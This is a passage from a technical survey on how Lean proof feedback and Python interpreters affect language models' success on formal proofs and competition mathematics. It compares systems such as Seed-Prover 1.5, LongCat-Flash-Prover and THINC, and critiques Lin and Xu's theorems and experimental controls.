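The developers used GRPO for reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the final proof passed Lean and 0 otherwise. When the model stopped improving, they collected its correct trajectories on problems it solved less than half the time. They kept the trajectories in which the model analysed Lean's feedback thoroughly, fine-tuned the model on them, and ran reinforcement learning again.

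With a single attempt per theorem, the larger StepFun model proved 70.0% of a corrected version of miniF2F and the smaller one proved 66.0%. Kimina-Prover-72B scored 63.9%, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is almost a hundred times the size of the smaller StepFun model, scored 61.9%. However, one StepFun attempt can include many checks by Lean, so counting attempts makes the models look more efficient than they are.

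StepFun also tested the larger version with different length limits. The model scored 58.3% with 4,096 tokens, 66.5% with 8,192, 68.9% with 12,288 and 70.0% with 20,480, so most of the improvement came from the first increase. These figures cannot show how much Lean's feedback contributed, because a higher limit allows more reasoning in words as well as more calls to Lean. StepFun also reports no version trained without Lean's output.

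In the transcripts, the model also responded to feedback other than errors. It restructured a proof that took Lean over 60 seconds to check, and it cleared warnings in proofs that had no errors.

### Lemmas, library search and Python

ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, from December 2025, can check lemmas one at a time, search Mathlib for theorems close in meaning to a query, and run Python. The model can use Python for numerical experiments before it commits to a proof.

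*Seed-Prover 1.5* trained its model with a reward of +1 for a complete proof that Lean accepts and −1 for anything else. It excluded problems that the model solved more than three times in a trial run and those it could not solve with any prompt. The model could solve some problems only after reading a summary of its earlier failures. Training presented these problems without the summary, so that the model would learn to solve them directly.

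Over more than 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. Meanwhile, the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10, and the average length from about 28,000 to 17,000 tokens. The developers conclude that the model learned to call tools more strategically, with less trial and error.

Part of the saving may come from memory, because the model searched Mathlib less as training went on, and the developers think it absorbed facts that it had previously looked up. But accuracy also rose on 200 PutnamBench problems that they used as a test, so the model did not merely memorize the training problems. It still adjusted how often it searched to the subject, with about ten searches per attempt on FATE-H and one or two on PutnamBench. Late in training, very long attempts (32,000 to 64,000 tokens) still had a negative average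 reward, which means that more of them failed than succeeded.

The trained prover alone solved 359 of the 660 PutnamBench problems, or 54%. It had up to 64 trajectories per problem, some of which began with its own summary of an earlier failure. The much higher score of 88%, or 580 problems, belongs to a larger system with three models:

1. A language model writes a proof in words.
2. A sketch model turns this into a Lean sketch.
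3. The trained prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma in the sketch.

If a lemma is too hard to prove, the system writes a new proof of it in words and splits it further. If the prover disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the sketch.

Lean's check alone was not enough to train the sketch model, because Lean will accept a sketch with false lemmas or one whose only lemma restates the theorem. The developers therefore gave a reward of +1 only if the sketch had at least three lemmas, Lean accepted its structure, and a language model judged it good enough. They gave a reward of −1 if the language model found even one lemma to be false.

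The full system used about 10 days of computing on an Nvidia H20 chip per problem. The 221 extra problems it solved reflect this larger search as well as the proofs in words and the sketches, and the developers do not separate these effects. The number of solved problems grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of computing. Most solutions came within the first few hours, but some took more than two days. On FATE-X, the prover alone solved 10 of 100 problems and the full system solved 33.

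In ByteDance's comparison from December 2025, Seed-Prover 1.5 led PutnamBench, ahead of Aleph Prover at 75.8%, Hilbert at 70.0% and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof at 56.1%. The systems used very different amounts of computation. AlphaProof, for example, used about 500 days of computing on one Google TPU chip for each problem.

### The same model with and without feedback

A better test of Lean's feedback would keep the model the same and limit the total number of checks. The LongCat team came close to this in March 2026 with *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, whose model has three skills:

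- Autoformalization turns a problem in ordinary language into a formal statement.
- Sketching breaks the theorem into lemmas.
- Proving completes either the whole theorem or the lemmas of a sketch.

The team first trained a specialist for each skill and used the specialists to generate training examples for the final model. For each statement, the prover wrote several complete proofs without tools. If they all failed, it tried to repair the one with the fewest errors using Lean's feedback. If the repair failed, the sketcher divided the theorem into lemmas for the prover to solve. The examples therefore include tool use mainly on problems that were hard to solve without it. For the cold start, the team kept one trajectory per problem, favouring short ones with few tool calls. It then trained the model using reinforcement learning with HisPO.

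The table compares three ways of using the finished model, each with a budget of 32.

| Method | miniF2F | ProofNet | ProverBench | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, no feedback | 84.4% | 19.9% | 49.9% | 4.9% |
| Whole proof with feedback | 90.2% | 36.1% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sketch with feedback | 93.9% | 47.3% | 66.5% | 28.9% |

Without feedback, the budget allows 32 independent proofs. With feedback, the number of attempts multiplied by the average number of tool calls is limited to 32, so a model that averages four calls per attempt gets only eight attempts. The model still solved about 14 more theorems with feedback on miniF2F, 30 more on ProofNet and 36 more on PutnamBench. This is stronger evidence that feedback helps than the results for Leanabell-Prover-V2 and StepFun-Prover, because the extra checks count against the budget.

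The budget does not limit tokens, however, and a model that reads and explains errors may write more text per check. LongCat's reinforcement learning also included extensive practice with Lean's feedback, which might have left the model unusually weak without it. In fact, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a much smaller specialist, did slightly better than LongCat at writing whole proofs without feedback. It scored 88.1% on miniF2F, 22.0% on ProofNet, 53.2% on ProverBench and 6.7% on PutnamBench. With feedback, LongCat beat those scores by 2.1 points on miniF2F, 14.1 on ProofNet, 4.7 on ProverBench and 3.7 on PutnamBench. This comparison is also imperfect, because the LongCat team replaced some faulty benchmark statements with its own corrections.

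On PutnamBench, sketching raised the score far more than feedback on whole proofs did. A larger budget and a tree search that keeps splitting difficult lemmas then raised it to 41.5% with 118 attempts. On miniF2F, the same method reached 97.1% with 72 attempts.

### General models with Lean as a tool

The LongCat team also tested general models, which had no special training in Lean, on writing whole proofs without tools. With 32 attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 65.6% of miniF2F. Gemini 3 Pro solved 56.2% of miniF2F and 1.2% of PutnamBench. The team concluded that general reasoning and coding ability does not readily lead to skill in formal proof.

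Two months earlier, *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had connected a general model, Claude Opus 4.5, to Lean through Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, with no further training. The agent solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. AxiomProver, a closed system from Axiom Math, also solved 12, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, and Harmonic's Aristotle solved 10.

While working on a Lean file, the agent can ask for the open goals at any line, compile a snippet separately, try several tactics at the same point, search Mathlib and ask another language model for advice. Another tool, the informal prover, writes a detailed proof in ordinary language. Gemini 3 Pro drafts this proof, and a second copy of Gemini looks for errors. The draft goes through up to 20 rounds of revision and is accepted only if it passes three separate checks for correctness.

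The agent solved 11 of the 12 problems with the informal prover but only 4 without it, even though it still had full access to Lean. A model can learn from Lean's messages why a line fails, but it can rarely get the idea behind a difficult proof from them. Some of the gain may also come from the additional strong model and computing that the informal prover added.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared two ways to run the informal prover on problem B4. Ten independent solutions did not lead to a Lean proof, but repeated correction led to one in five rounds. This result comes from only one problem, but revision also had an advantage in the LongCat and Leanabell results.

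Problem A5 needed a different approach. Its main step is a lemma that alternating permutations are the most numerous among all permutations with a certain property. The agent kept getting stuck on this lemma, and the researchers suspected that its context had become too long for it to follow instructions well. They gave the lemma to a separate agent with a fresh context and a hint from GPT-5.2. The final proof had 3,263 lines and took 34 hours. The budget for A5 was about $1,000, compared with about $50 for most other problems.

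A general agent can also do work that provers aren't trained to do. Liu, Zhou and colleagues used theirs to formalize a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, which bound certain integrals. A mathematician, a Lean expert and the agent wrote more than 8,000 lines of Lean in under two weeks of intermittent work. The agent added about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own. It sometimes corrected a statement it found to be false, then continued.

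Changing a statement is useful in a project like this, but on a benchmark it would mean solving a different problem. The software in *Goedel-Architect* (2026) prevents this by keeping only the proof from the model's submitted main theorem and attaching it to the original statement. It discards any other definitions or lemmas in the submission. The model can compile fragments to test an idea, but these never count as a solution. The prompt tells the model to settle on a plan and test it in Lean early, because long silent reasoning and repeated library searches rarely produce a proof.

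Some researchers still train small provers that search one tactic at a time. Kripner and Straka trained one whose model both suggests tactics and estimates how many levels of proof remain. When a tactic splits a goal, the system can search the parts separately. The training rewards shallow proofs, and the system deletes unnecessary steps from the proofs it finds. In one training run, it could shorten 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

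NanoProof solved 50.8% of miniF2F problems with 16 attempts, well below the best language models, but its training and testing took less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. Kripner and Straka leave open whether a small search model could match a large language model given equal compute, and they suggest the strongest method may combine the two.

### Lean during the search or after it

A model that solves an open problem may work with Lean from the beginning, or it may find the whole argument in words and translate it into Lean afterwards. The computer-checked proof establishes the theorem equally well in both cases, but it is evidence that Lean's feedback helps a model discover proofs only if the model used Lean during the search.

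ByteDance tested Seed-Prover 1.5, which used Lean during its search, on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Seed-Prover 1.5* lists 15 that the system solved. The developers considered these relatively simple and left out others whose formal statements had turned out to be trivial or simplified versions of the real problems. In December 2025 they thought the system was still some way from helping with research on major open problems. AI systems have since produced computer-checked proofs for much harder problems.

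For the Brascamp–Lieb work, by contrast, the mathematician had already written the paper, including its main results, when the formalization began. Lean and the agent checked the details and sometimes refined them.

*OpenProver* (2026) uses Lean both while searching for a proof and after drafting one. Several models search in parallel and can use Lean to check any intermediate result. Once they have a complete proof in words, the system tries to formalize it. If Lean rejects the attempt, the system repairs the Lean code, or returns to the proof in words if the error reveals a flaw in the argument.

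A system that uses Lean during its search might produce the same final Lean file as one that writes the file only after the search. To learn what Lean contributed, a reader needs the developers' account of the search or a record of the tool calls.

There are good reasons to find a proof in words first. ByteDance's developers point out that DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote nearly perfect solutions to the 2024 Putnam in ordinary language, while AlphaProof solved only 56% of PutnamBench, whose problems are easier on average. *OpenProver* likewise cites as a basic limitation that formalizing a proof is often harder than finding it in words, although formalizing should become easier as Lean's libraries grow.

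## What a Python interpreter adds to text-only reasoning

Unlike Lean, a Python interpreter does not check proofs, so the case for using one depends on whether it helps models solve more problems. Lin and Xu use two theorems to argue that an interpreter lets a model reach correct solutions that a text-only model would almost never write or could not fit into its context window. Their argument addresses the possible objection that an interpreter only saves effort, since anything a program computes can also be worked out by hand.

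### What a model can produce

Lin and Xu start from an earlier result known as the "invisible leash". Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model writes, so training cannot make a correct solution more likely if the starting model gives it zero probability.

For a problem x, a model gives each possible trajectory y a probability p(y | x). The theorems use three sets:

- The support contains every trajectory with a probability above zero.
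- The empirical support contains every trajectory with a probability of at least ε, for a chosen threshold ε. With ε = 0.001, these are the trajectories that the model writes at least once in a thousand attempts on average.
- The feasible support under a token budget B contains strategies, where a strategy is a group of trajectories that use the same core algorithm. A strategy belongs to the set if the model has some chance of carrying it out in at most B tokens, counting the problem, the model's text and everything that passes to and from the tool.

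A language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so its plain support contains every possible text, including every correct solution. The other two sets are more useful because they exclude text the model could write only by extraordinary luck or at impossible length.

The first theorem is about empirical support. It claims that, for some threshold and some family of problems, the set for a model with a tool contains everything in the set for a text-only model, and more besides. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box H that answers each new question with m random bits and repeats its answer if someone asks again. The problem is to find H(x), and the proof has three steps:

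1. A model with a tool can choose never to call it, so it can write anything that the text-only model can write.
2. Let y\* be a correct trajectory that contains the value of H(x). The model with the tool gets this value by asking. The text-only model has to guess m bits, and succeeds with probability 2^−m. If the two models are otherwise identical, then q(y\* | x) = p(y\* | x) · 2^−m, where q is the text-only model and p the model with the tool.
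3. For a large enough m, one can choose an ε between these two probabilities. Then y\* is in the empirical support of the model with the tool and outside that of the other.

For example, if the model with the tool writes y\* in one attempt out of ten and the output has 20 bits, the text-only model writes y\* about once in ten million attempts. With 256 bits, the chance of guessing the output correctly is about one in 10⁷⁷.

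The second theorem is about length. A Python loop that checks every whole number up to N takes a few dozen tokens, whether N is a hundred or ten million:

`for n in range(1, N + 1): check(n)`

A text-only model that follows the same strategy has to write "for n = 1, I perform the check", then the same for n = 2, and so on. At ten tokens per case, ten million cases take 100 million tokens, about 6,000 times the 16,384-token limit in Lin and Xu's experiments.

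### Where the proofs need repair

Step 1 of the random-oracle proof works for plain support but not for empirical support. A model's probabilities over all trajectories add up to one, so giving some probability to tool calls leaves less for text. Suppose a text-only model writes a certain solution with probability 0.0010. If the same model is given a tool and calls it in 30% of attempts, the probability of the text solution falls to about 0.0007. With ε = 0.0008, the solution is in the empirical support of the text-only model but not in that of the model with the tool. A model that never called its tool would keep the text solution in its empirical support, but not y\*.

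A narrower claim, limited to correct answers to the random-oracle question, avoids the problem. For any reasonable threshold, the text-only model almost certainly has no correct trajectory above it, while the model with the tool has at least one. This shows that a tool can make a practically unreachable answer reachable, but not that a model keeps all of its old solutions when it gets a tool.

The oracle is also a poor stand-in for Python. Lin and Xu offer SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic function, as a practical counterpart, but SHA-256 is a published sequence of additions and bit operations. A model could carry these out in text without guessing, though the work would be long and error-prone. Python cannot compute a true random oracle either, unless it has access to one. The proof is a better fit for tools that return information the model doesn't have, such as search engines, and Lin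 and Xu extend their argument to these in an appendix.

The theorem about budgets has its quantifiers in the wrong order. As published, it claims that there is a single problem size, n_B, at which the model with the tool has a strictly larger feasible support whatever the budget. No fixed size works for every budget, because a large enough budget can hold all the written checks. For example, 200 million tokens are enough for the ten million checks above. The proof instead supports the claim that for every budget B there is a size n_B, which depends on B, beyond which the written version no longer fits. At ten tokens per case, the limit is about 1,600 cases for a budget of 16,384 tokens and twice that for a budget twice as large.

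Even the corrected theorem is based only on token counts, not running time, so a loop over 10¹⁵ cases counts as feasible although it would not finish in any ordinary sandbox. The theorem also applies only to data with a short description. Python can solve one of Lin and Xu's examples, a system of 1,000 linear equations, in a single call. But if the problem lists all million coefficients, they fill the prompt with or without a tool.

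More importantly, the theorem compares strategies, and one problem may have several. No model could write out a check of n² + n + 41 for the first ten million values of n. But it needs only the short algebraic argument about multiples of 41 to show that the formula doesn't always give primes.

For any fixed token budget, a model can run some calculations in Python that it could not write out in text. Some tools also return information that a text-only model could only guess. Experiments are needed to show how many real problems depend on either advantage and how often a model produces the right program.

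### Access without training

The two Qwen3 models mentioned earlier did worse on BeyondAIME with access to Python. Three other groups tested models before and after training them with an interpreter. Hwang and colleagues used five sets of competition problems. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 37 reasoning and planning tasks. *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used three sets of questions from science and other subjects. The table gives average accuracy, and "before" means before any training with the interpreter.

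| Model | Test | Text only, before | Python, before | Python, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Competition problems | 32.2% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Competition problems | 65.0% | 62.6% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37 tasks | 18.3% | 20.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 tasks | 32.2% | 38.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37 tasks | 44.1% | 44.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Science and other subjects | 44.7% | 38.7% | 53.2% |
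| Qwen2.5-32B | Science and other subjects | 51.8% | 46.6% | 62.0% |

Access alone lowered the score in four of the seven rows and raised it by more than two points in only one. Some of these changes are within the margin of error. For example, the drop for Qwen3-4B-Thinking could be chance, because its 95% confidence intervals extend almost six points on each side.

An average can also hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. For Qwen2.5-14B, Python raised accuracy from 22.3% to 33.7% on SymBench, a set of symbolic puzzles, but lowered it from 80.4% to 70.4% on Big-Bench-Hard, a mixture of logic and language questions. It made no difference on the puzzles in Reasoning Gym.

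GPT-4o did benefit from access to an interpreter, but OpenAI had already trained it to use one. On the same 37 tasks, it scored 58.6% with text alone and 70.9% with Python. It too improved on SymBench (43.1% to 63.9%) but not on Big-Bench-Hard (87.3% to 85.9%).

A correct program doesn't help if the model ignores its output. Chen, Liu and colleagues show an example in which GPT-5 reaches a wrong answer by reasoning in text. When they prompt it to use code, it writes a program that produces the right answer, but it still gives the answer from its text reasoning.

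The last column of the table combines the effect of Python with the effect of training. To separate them, researchers have to train a text-only model in the same way.

### The same training with and without Python

Feng and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For the version with Python, they took written solutions and had a model replace the manual calculations with code and its output. They fine-tuned Qwen on these examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. For the text-only version, they fine-tuned Qwen on text solutions, then used reinforcement learning without the interpreter. They ran each exam 32 times and averaged the scores.

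| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Cold start with Python | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Text-only cold start and reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Cold start and reinforcement learning with Python | 67.0% | 49.3% |

With similar training, the model with Python scored 27.0 points higher than the text-only model on the 2024 exam and 12.6 points higher on the 2025 exam, or about eight and four more correct answers out of 30. The model with Python reached these scores after 400 training steps, while the text-only model trained for 1,080.

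Text-only training raised the score on the 2024 exam by 13.3 points, half as much as Python then added. On the 2025 exam, it raised the score by 24.8 points, about twice as much as Python added. The measured benefit of Python therefore depends heavily on which problems are in the test.

Reinforcement learning also changed what the model used Python for. Feng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the purpose of each piece of code. Calculation and checking were the main purposes before and after training, but the other purposes became more varied. The programs grew to almost five times their original length. By the end of training, the model wrote code for nearly 98% of the exam questions.

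Lin and Xu asked whether a text-only model could catch up if it had more attempts. This matters because reinforcement learning in text often makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without helping it solve many new ones. They trained Qwen3-8B with Python on 10,000 problems for three epochs, with eight rollouts per problem and at most 16,384 tokens per response. They then sampled up to 256 responses to every test problem. They built Omni-MATH-512 from the 512 hardest Omni-MATH problems whose answers a program could check reliably.

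| Attempts per problem | AIME 2024, Python / text | AIME 2025, Python / text | Omni-MATH-512, Python / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% / 63.3% | 68.4% / 51.8% | 51.3% / 35.9% |
| 8 | 88.3% / 80.5% | 87.9% / 72.6% | 68.7% / 51.5% |
| 64 | 93.1% / 86.5% | 95.0% / 79.8% | 78.0% / 62.7% |
| 256 | 96.7% / 90.0% | 96.7% / 86.7% | 82.0% / 68.4% |

Even with 256 attempts per problem, the text-only model solved fewer problems than the model with Python. On Omni-MATH-512, it needed all 256 to solve about as many as the model with Python solved in eight. This set is better evidence than the two smaller AIME exams, where the gaps at 256 attempts are only two and three questions. Of its problems, 79 (15.4%) were solvable only with Python and nine (1.8%) only without it. A model with a tool may not keep every solution it had before, though some of those nine may be bad luck in random sampling.

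Part of the gap between the two models may come from training rather than from Python. Lin and Xu did train a text-only model by reinforcement learning, and compared its accuracy during training with that of the model using Python. But in the comparison over many attempts, they describe only the model using Python as trained by reinforcement learning, and call the other Qwen3-8B. Training is more likely to contribute to the gap at one attempt than at 256, because earlier work on text-only models found that reinforcement learning mostly improves accuracy on the first few attempts.

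The 16,384-token limit probably also favours Python, since writing out calculations uses more tokens than running code does. A user with the same limit would see the same benefit, but a higher limit might reduce the gap.

### Problems that do not call for an algorithm

If Python helped only with long calculations, it would make little difference to problems that depend on a clever idea. Lin and Xu gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each Omni-MATH-512 problem with an outline of its solution, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the problem suited an algorithmic solution. A 5 means a textbook algorithm solves the problem directly, a 3 means a program helps only after a significant mathematical insight, and a 1 means computation cannot solve it. Most problems scored between 2 and 4.

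Python helped most with problems rated 4 or above, as expected. But the model with Python also solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems rated 2.5 or below than the model without it, in 256 attempts.

One of their examples shows how a program can help after an insight. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of length b, and fits inside a circle of radius a + b with all its corners on the circle. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, for which such a polygon exists with a and b different. The model sets x = a/(a + b) and reasons in words that the sides fit exactly when

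m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The model then writes a short program that tests all 10,000 pairs for a solution x between 0 and 1, leaving out x = 1/2, where a and b are equal. The program prints 940, which is the model's answer. Python couldn't have supplied the equation, which took some thought, but a text-only model with the same equation would still need a way to avoid 10,000 numerical checks.

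In another example, the model uses Python to test a guess. The problem is to find the largest λ such that, for any positive p, q, r and s, at least one of two cubic equations has a root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model tries p = q = r = s = 1 and gets |b|/|a| = √3. It then computes the roots of three other cubics numerically, finds only larger ratios for their complex roots, and uses algebra to show that √3 is the answer.

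Lin and Xu describe this last step as constructing a rigorous proof, but it contains an error. The model concludes that every non-real root has a ratio of at least √3. The cubic z³ + 3z² + 3.01z + 1.01 has the allowed form, but its root −1 + 0.1i has a ratio of 0.1. The final answer is still correct, so the attempt counts as a success.

This example suggests that Python helps with abstract problems partly by letting models test guesses. Every problem in the set has a final answer that a program can check, even if the intended solution is a proof. A few numerical experiments can make a guess more likely to be right without supplying the idea that would justify it. The 9-point gap is therefore good evidence that Python helps models find answers to such problems, but weaker evidence that it helps models understand them.

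### Letting the code carry the reasoning

Most models in these studies reason in words and stop now and then to run code. In May 2026, Hwang and colleagues tried the opposite arrangement with a method called THINC, short for "thinking in code". The model writes one short plan in words and then only programs until the final answer. A trajectory has the form

τ = (q, t₁, c₁, o₁, c₂, o₂, …, c_N, o_N, a)

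The model writes one piece of text, t₁, instead of one before every program. This text should describe a strategy and leave the derivation to the code. This removes the places where the model could make an arithmetic mistake in words and copy it into its next program.

The researchers trained two models, THINC-1.7B and THINC-4B, on the supervised examples described earlier and then with three stages of reinforcement learning. After two passes through about 17,000 problems, they removed those that the model solved every time. THINC-4B improved throughout, without its responses getting much longer.

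The tests used 16 sampled responses per problem, each with at most 32,000 tokens. The closest comparison to THINC-4B is ASTER-4B, which alternates words and code. Both models started from the same model, had teachers of similar ability and were trained with similar reinforcement learning procedures.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
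| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, text only | 79.2% | 73.1% | 76.7% | 50.2% | 45.8% | 65.0% ± 5.7 |
| The same model, prompted to use Python | 77.3% | 69.6% | 72.3% | 46.0% | 47.8% | 62.6% ± 5.6 |
| ASTER-4B | 78.8% | 84.6% | 78.8% | 73.1% | 54.0% | 73.8% ± 4.7 |
| THINC-4B | 88.3% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 74.0% | 56.1% | 78.1% ± 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, text only | 90.6% | 80.6% | 82.1% | 68.8% | 54.1% | 75.2% ± 5.1 |

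THINC-4B scored 13.1 points higher on average than its starting model did when reasoning in text. It also scored slightly higher than a text-only model with almost 60 times as many parameters, but the difference is too small to rank the two with confidence.

THINC-4B's lead over ASTER-4B is less certain. The average difference is 4.3 points, and the confidence intervals overlap (73.7% to 82.5% for THINC-4B and 69.1% to 78.5% for ASTER-4B), though that doesn't rule out a real difference. Because both models answered the same problems, a problem-by-problem comparison would be more sensitive, but Hwang and colleagues don't report one. THINC-4B was ahead on all five benchmarks, but by only about a point on AIME 2025 and HMMT.

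The trained model relies heavily on code. It writes an average of 349 lines of code per response, compared with 102 for ASTER-4B and 261 for the ReTool model. In 99.2% of its responses, the final answer appears in the output of at least one program, compared with 88.4% for ReTool and 74.3% for rStar2-Agent. These answers came through the interpreter, but the programs could still be wrong.

THINC-4B recovers well from crashes, even though it writes no text between programs. When its first program crashed, it still reached the right answer in more than 60% of cases, as it did after two or three crashes in a row. After five in a row, it succeeded in 33.3% of cases. ASTER-4B fell from 52.1% after one crash to 18.5% after five, and rStar2-Agent fell from 39.1% to zero. The comparison is imperfect because each model crashes on different problems, and long runs of crashes may be rare.

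The format still includes some reasoning in words, because the teacher is prompted to write code comments that explain what each step computes and why. Python ignores comments, so the reasoning in them is as unchecked as any other text.

In one printed trajectory, for example, the problem is to count the whole numbers up to 100 that equal a + b + ab for two different positive whole numbers a and b. In its plan, the model notes that a + b + ab = (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1 and proposes a brute-force search. The first program finds 70 such numbers. In the second program, the model argues in a comment that it was safe to stop the inner loop early, then counts again. Three more programs split the numbers into odd and even, repeat the count in another form, and list the 30 missing numbers.

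The answer is right, but four of the five programs only confirm it. Hwang and colleagues had criticized other models for using code this way. The problem also has a short solution in words, which the model didn't need because it used a search. A number n qualifies when n + 1 is a product of two different whole numbers greater than 1, and this excludes only primes and squares of primes. Between 2 and 101 there are 26 primes and 4 squares of primes, which leaves 70.

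### Beyond competition mathematics

*R1-Code-Interpreter* is the broadest of these studies. Chen, Liu and colleagues collected 144 tasks in logic, spatial reasoning, ordering, optimization, search and mathematics, training on 107 and testing on the other 37. GPT-4o generated the trajectories for supervised training, and the researchers kept 6,500 that had correct answers.

In one task, Blocksworld, the model must find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. In a printed example, the trained model writes a program that follows one line of moves as far as it can before trying another. The program times out after 60 seconds, so the model switches to A\*, a search method that tries the most promising moves first, and finds a solution. It then writes a third program that carries out the moves and confirms that they reach the goal. Such puzzles are well suited to an interpreter because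 checking a plan is much easier than finding one.

Reinforcement learning was difficult across 107 different tasks. Training on all of them raised the average score by only 3.3 points, while training on a single task raised that task's score by up to 27.4. In many groups, the rollouts were all correct or all wrong, so the model could learn nothing from them.

To address this, the researchers put the most informative problems first. They had the model attempt each problem 20 times in various ways and scored the problem as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. This score is 1 when half of the attempts succeed and 0 when all or none do. They began training with the highest-scoring quarter of the problems and added the others in stages.

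The 14-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% on the test tasks after supervised training, 63.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 72.4% after staged reinforcement learning. Changing the order of the problems therefore raised the score by 8.8 points with the same interpreter.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on an equal number of text-only solutions, and another on single-program solutions. Both improved less than the model that learned to use the interpreter over several turns, especially on the test tasks. This is evidence that using Python helps beyond the benefit of practice on puzzles, although the comparison covers only supervised training.

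Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether a model that practises with Python only on mathematics can use it in other subjects. After reinforcement learning, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2% on questions from science and other subjects, while the starting model, reasoning only in text, averaged 44.7%. Their 32-billion-parameter model rose from 51.8% to 62.0%. They designed a reward and a prompt format to encourage this transfer, but SimpleTIR, which has neither, reached 52.1% at the smaller size, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on them.

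The improvement at other subjects may not depend on Python. A text-only model trained by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics might also have improved at them, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

Outside mathematics, a model also has to get the units and assumptions right, and the interpreter cannot check these. Chen, Yang and colleagues illustrate the use of Python in chemistry with a problem about the gas NOCl, which breaks down into NO and chlorine. The problem gives an equilibrium constant of 0.060 and the starting pressures in torr, and asks for the final pressure of NO. The program puts the pressures into the formula in torr, which makes NO fall from 43 torr to about 37. However, such constants are usually defined for pressures in bar or atmospheres, and with those units the reaction runs the other way and the pressure of NO rises. The program ends by recalculating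 the constant as a check, but it uses torr again and so cannot reveal the mistake.

Tests on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond give a mixed picture:

- The 14-billion-parameter R1-Code-Interpreter model scored 50.2%, up from 40.1% for its starting model in text.
- THINC-4B scored 66.5%, compared with 66.3% for its starting model.
- ASTER-4B scored 63.4%, about three points below the same starting model.

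Hwang and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of 16 attempts. THINC-4B scored 91.4% and its starting model 83.8%. With four options per question, though, random guessing would score about 99% on this measure, so a higher score may just mean that the model's answers vary more.

R1-Code-Interpreter was trained on many kinds of reasoning, starting from an older model that left more room for improvement. THINC-4B and ASTER-4B started from a model that already reasoned well, and training them to use Python in mathematics brought little or no average gain in science.

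The recipe can also work with other tools. Feng and colleagues replaced the interpreter with a search engine and reached 46.6% on GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that look things up, compared with 40.7% for the best competing system built on the same model. This result is about training with tools in general, since the search engine did work that Python could not.

### Calculation, search and training

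These studies don't divide the total gain exactly, but they do suggest where its parts come from.

Exact calculation helps most when the model already has a method but the numbers are awkward. The clearest evidence is still the early PAL experiment with seven-digit numbers, in which accuracy fell far less when the model wrote programs than when it did the arithmetic in text. In a more recent geometry example from Lin and Xu, the model finds coordinates for a triangle and leaves a long series of vector calculations to Python. This part of the gain should shrink as models get better at arithmetic in text.

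Search is harder to do without an interpreter. By the corrected budget theorem, even a model that makes no mistakes would need a great many tokens to test 10,000 polygons. Consistent with this, GPT-4o gained the most from Python on symbolic puzzles (20.8 points), and Lin and Xu found the widest gap on problems that suit an algorithm. A text-only model can compete only if it finds an argument that makes the search unnecessary.

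Much of the benefit that papers attribute to tools comes from training. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues repeated the ReTool recipe on smaller models and measured average accuracy on two AIME exams and MATH500. Qwen3-8B scored 51.8% at the start, 52.1% after supervised training and 74.0% after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 28.2%, 33.1% and 44.7% at the same stages. They didn't train a text-only model for comparison, so the final scores combine the effects of training and tool use.

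They also show how much the examples matter when the tool stays the same. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the supervised examples to include four habits: checking results, abandoning failed approaches, dividing a problem into smaller goals and working backwards from the goal. With the rewritten examples, the score after reinforcement learning rose from 44.7% to 49.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but fell from 74.0% to 65.6% for Qwen3-8B. Both changes are larger than the gap between THINC-4B and ASTER-4B, two models that also learned from different examples. THINC's format may therefore not be the only reason for its lead.

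The gap also narrows when the text-only model can write more or is a better model. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 45.8% on BeyondAIME in text with a limit of 32,000 tokens. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* reports 54.3% for what appears to be the same model with a much higher limit, which is close to THINC-4B's 56.1%. On the 37 tasks in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, the newer Qwen3-14B scored 62.4% in text alone, compared with 44.1% for Qwen2.5-14B.

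However, letting a model write more does not always make text-only reasoning as accurate as reasoning with Python. After reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* still scored about 13 points higher on BeyondAIME with Python than without it.

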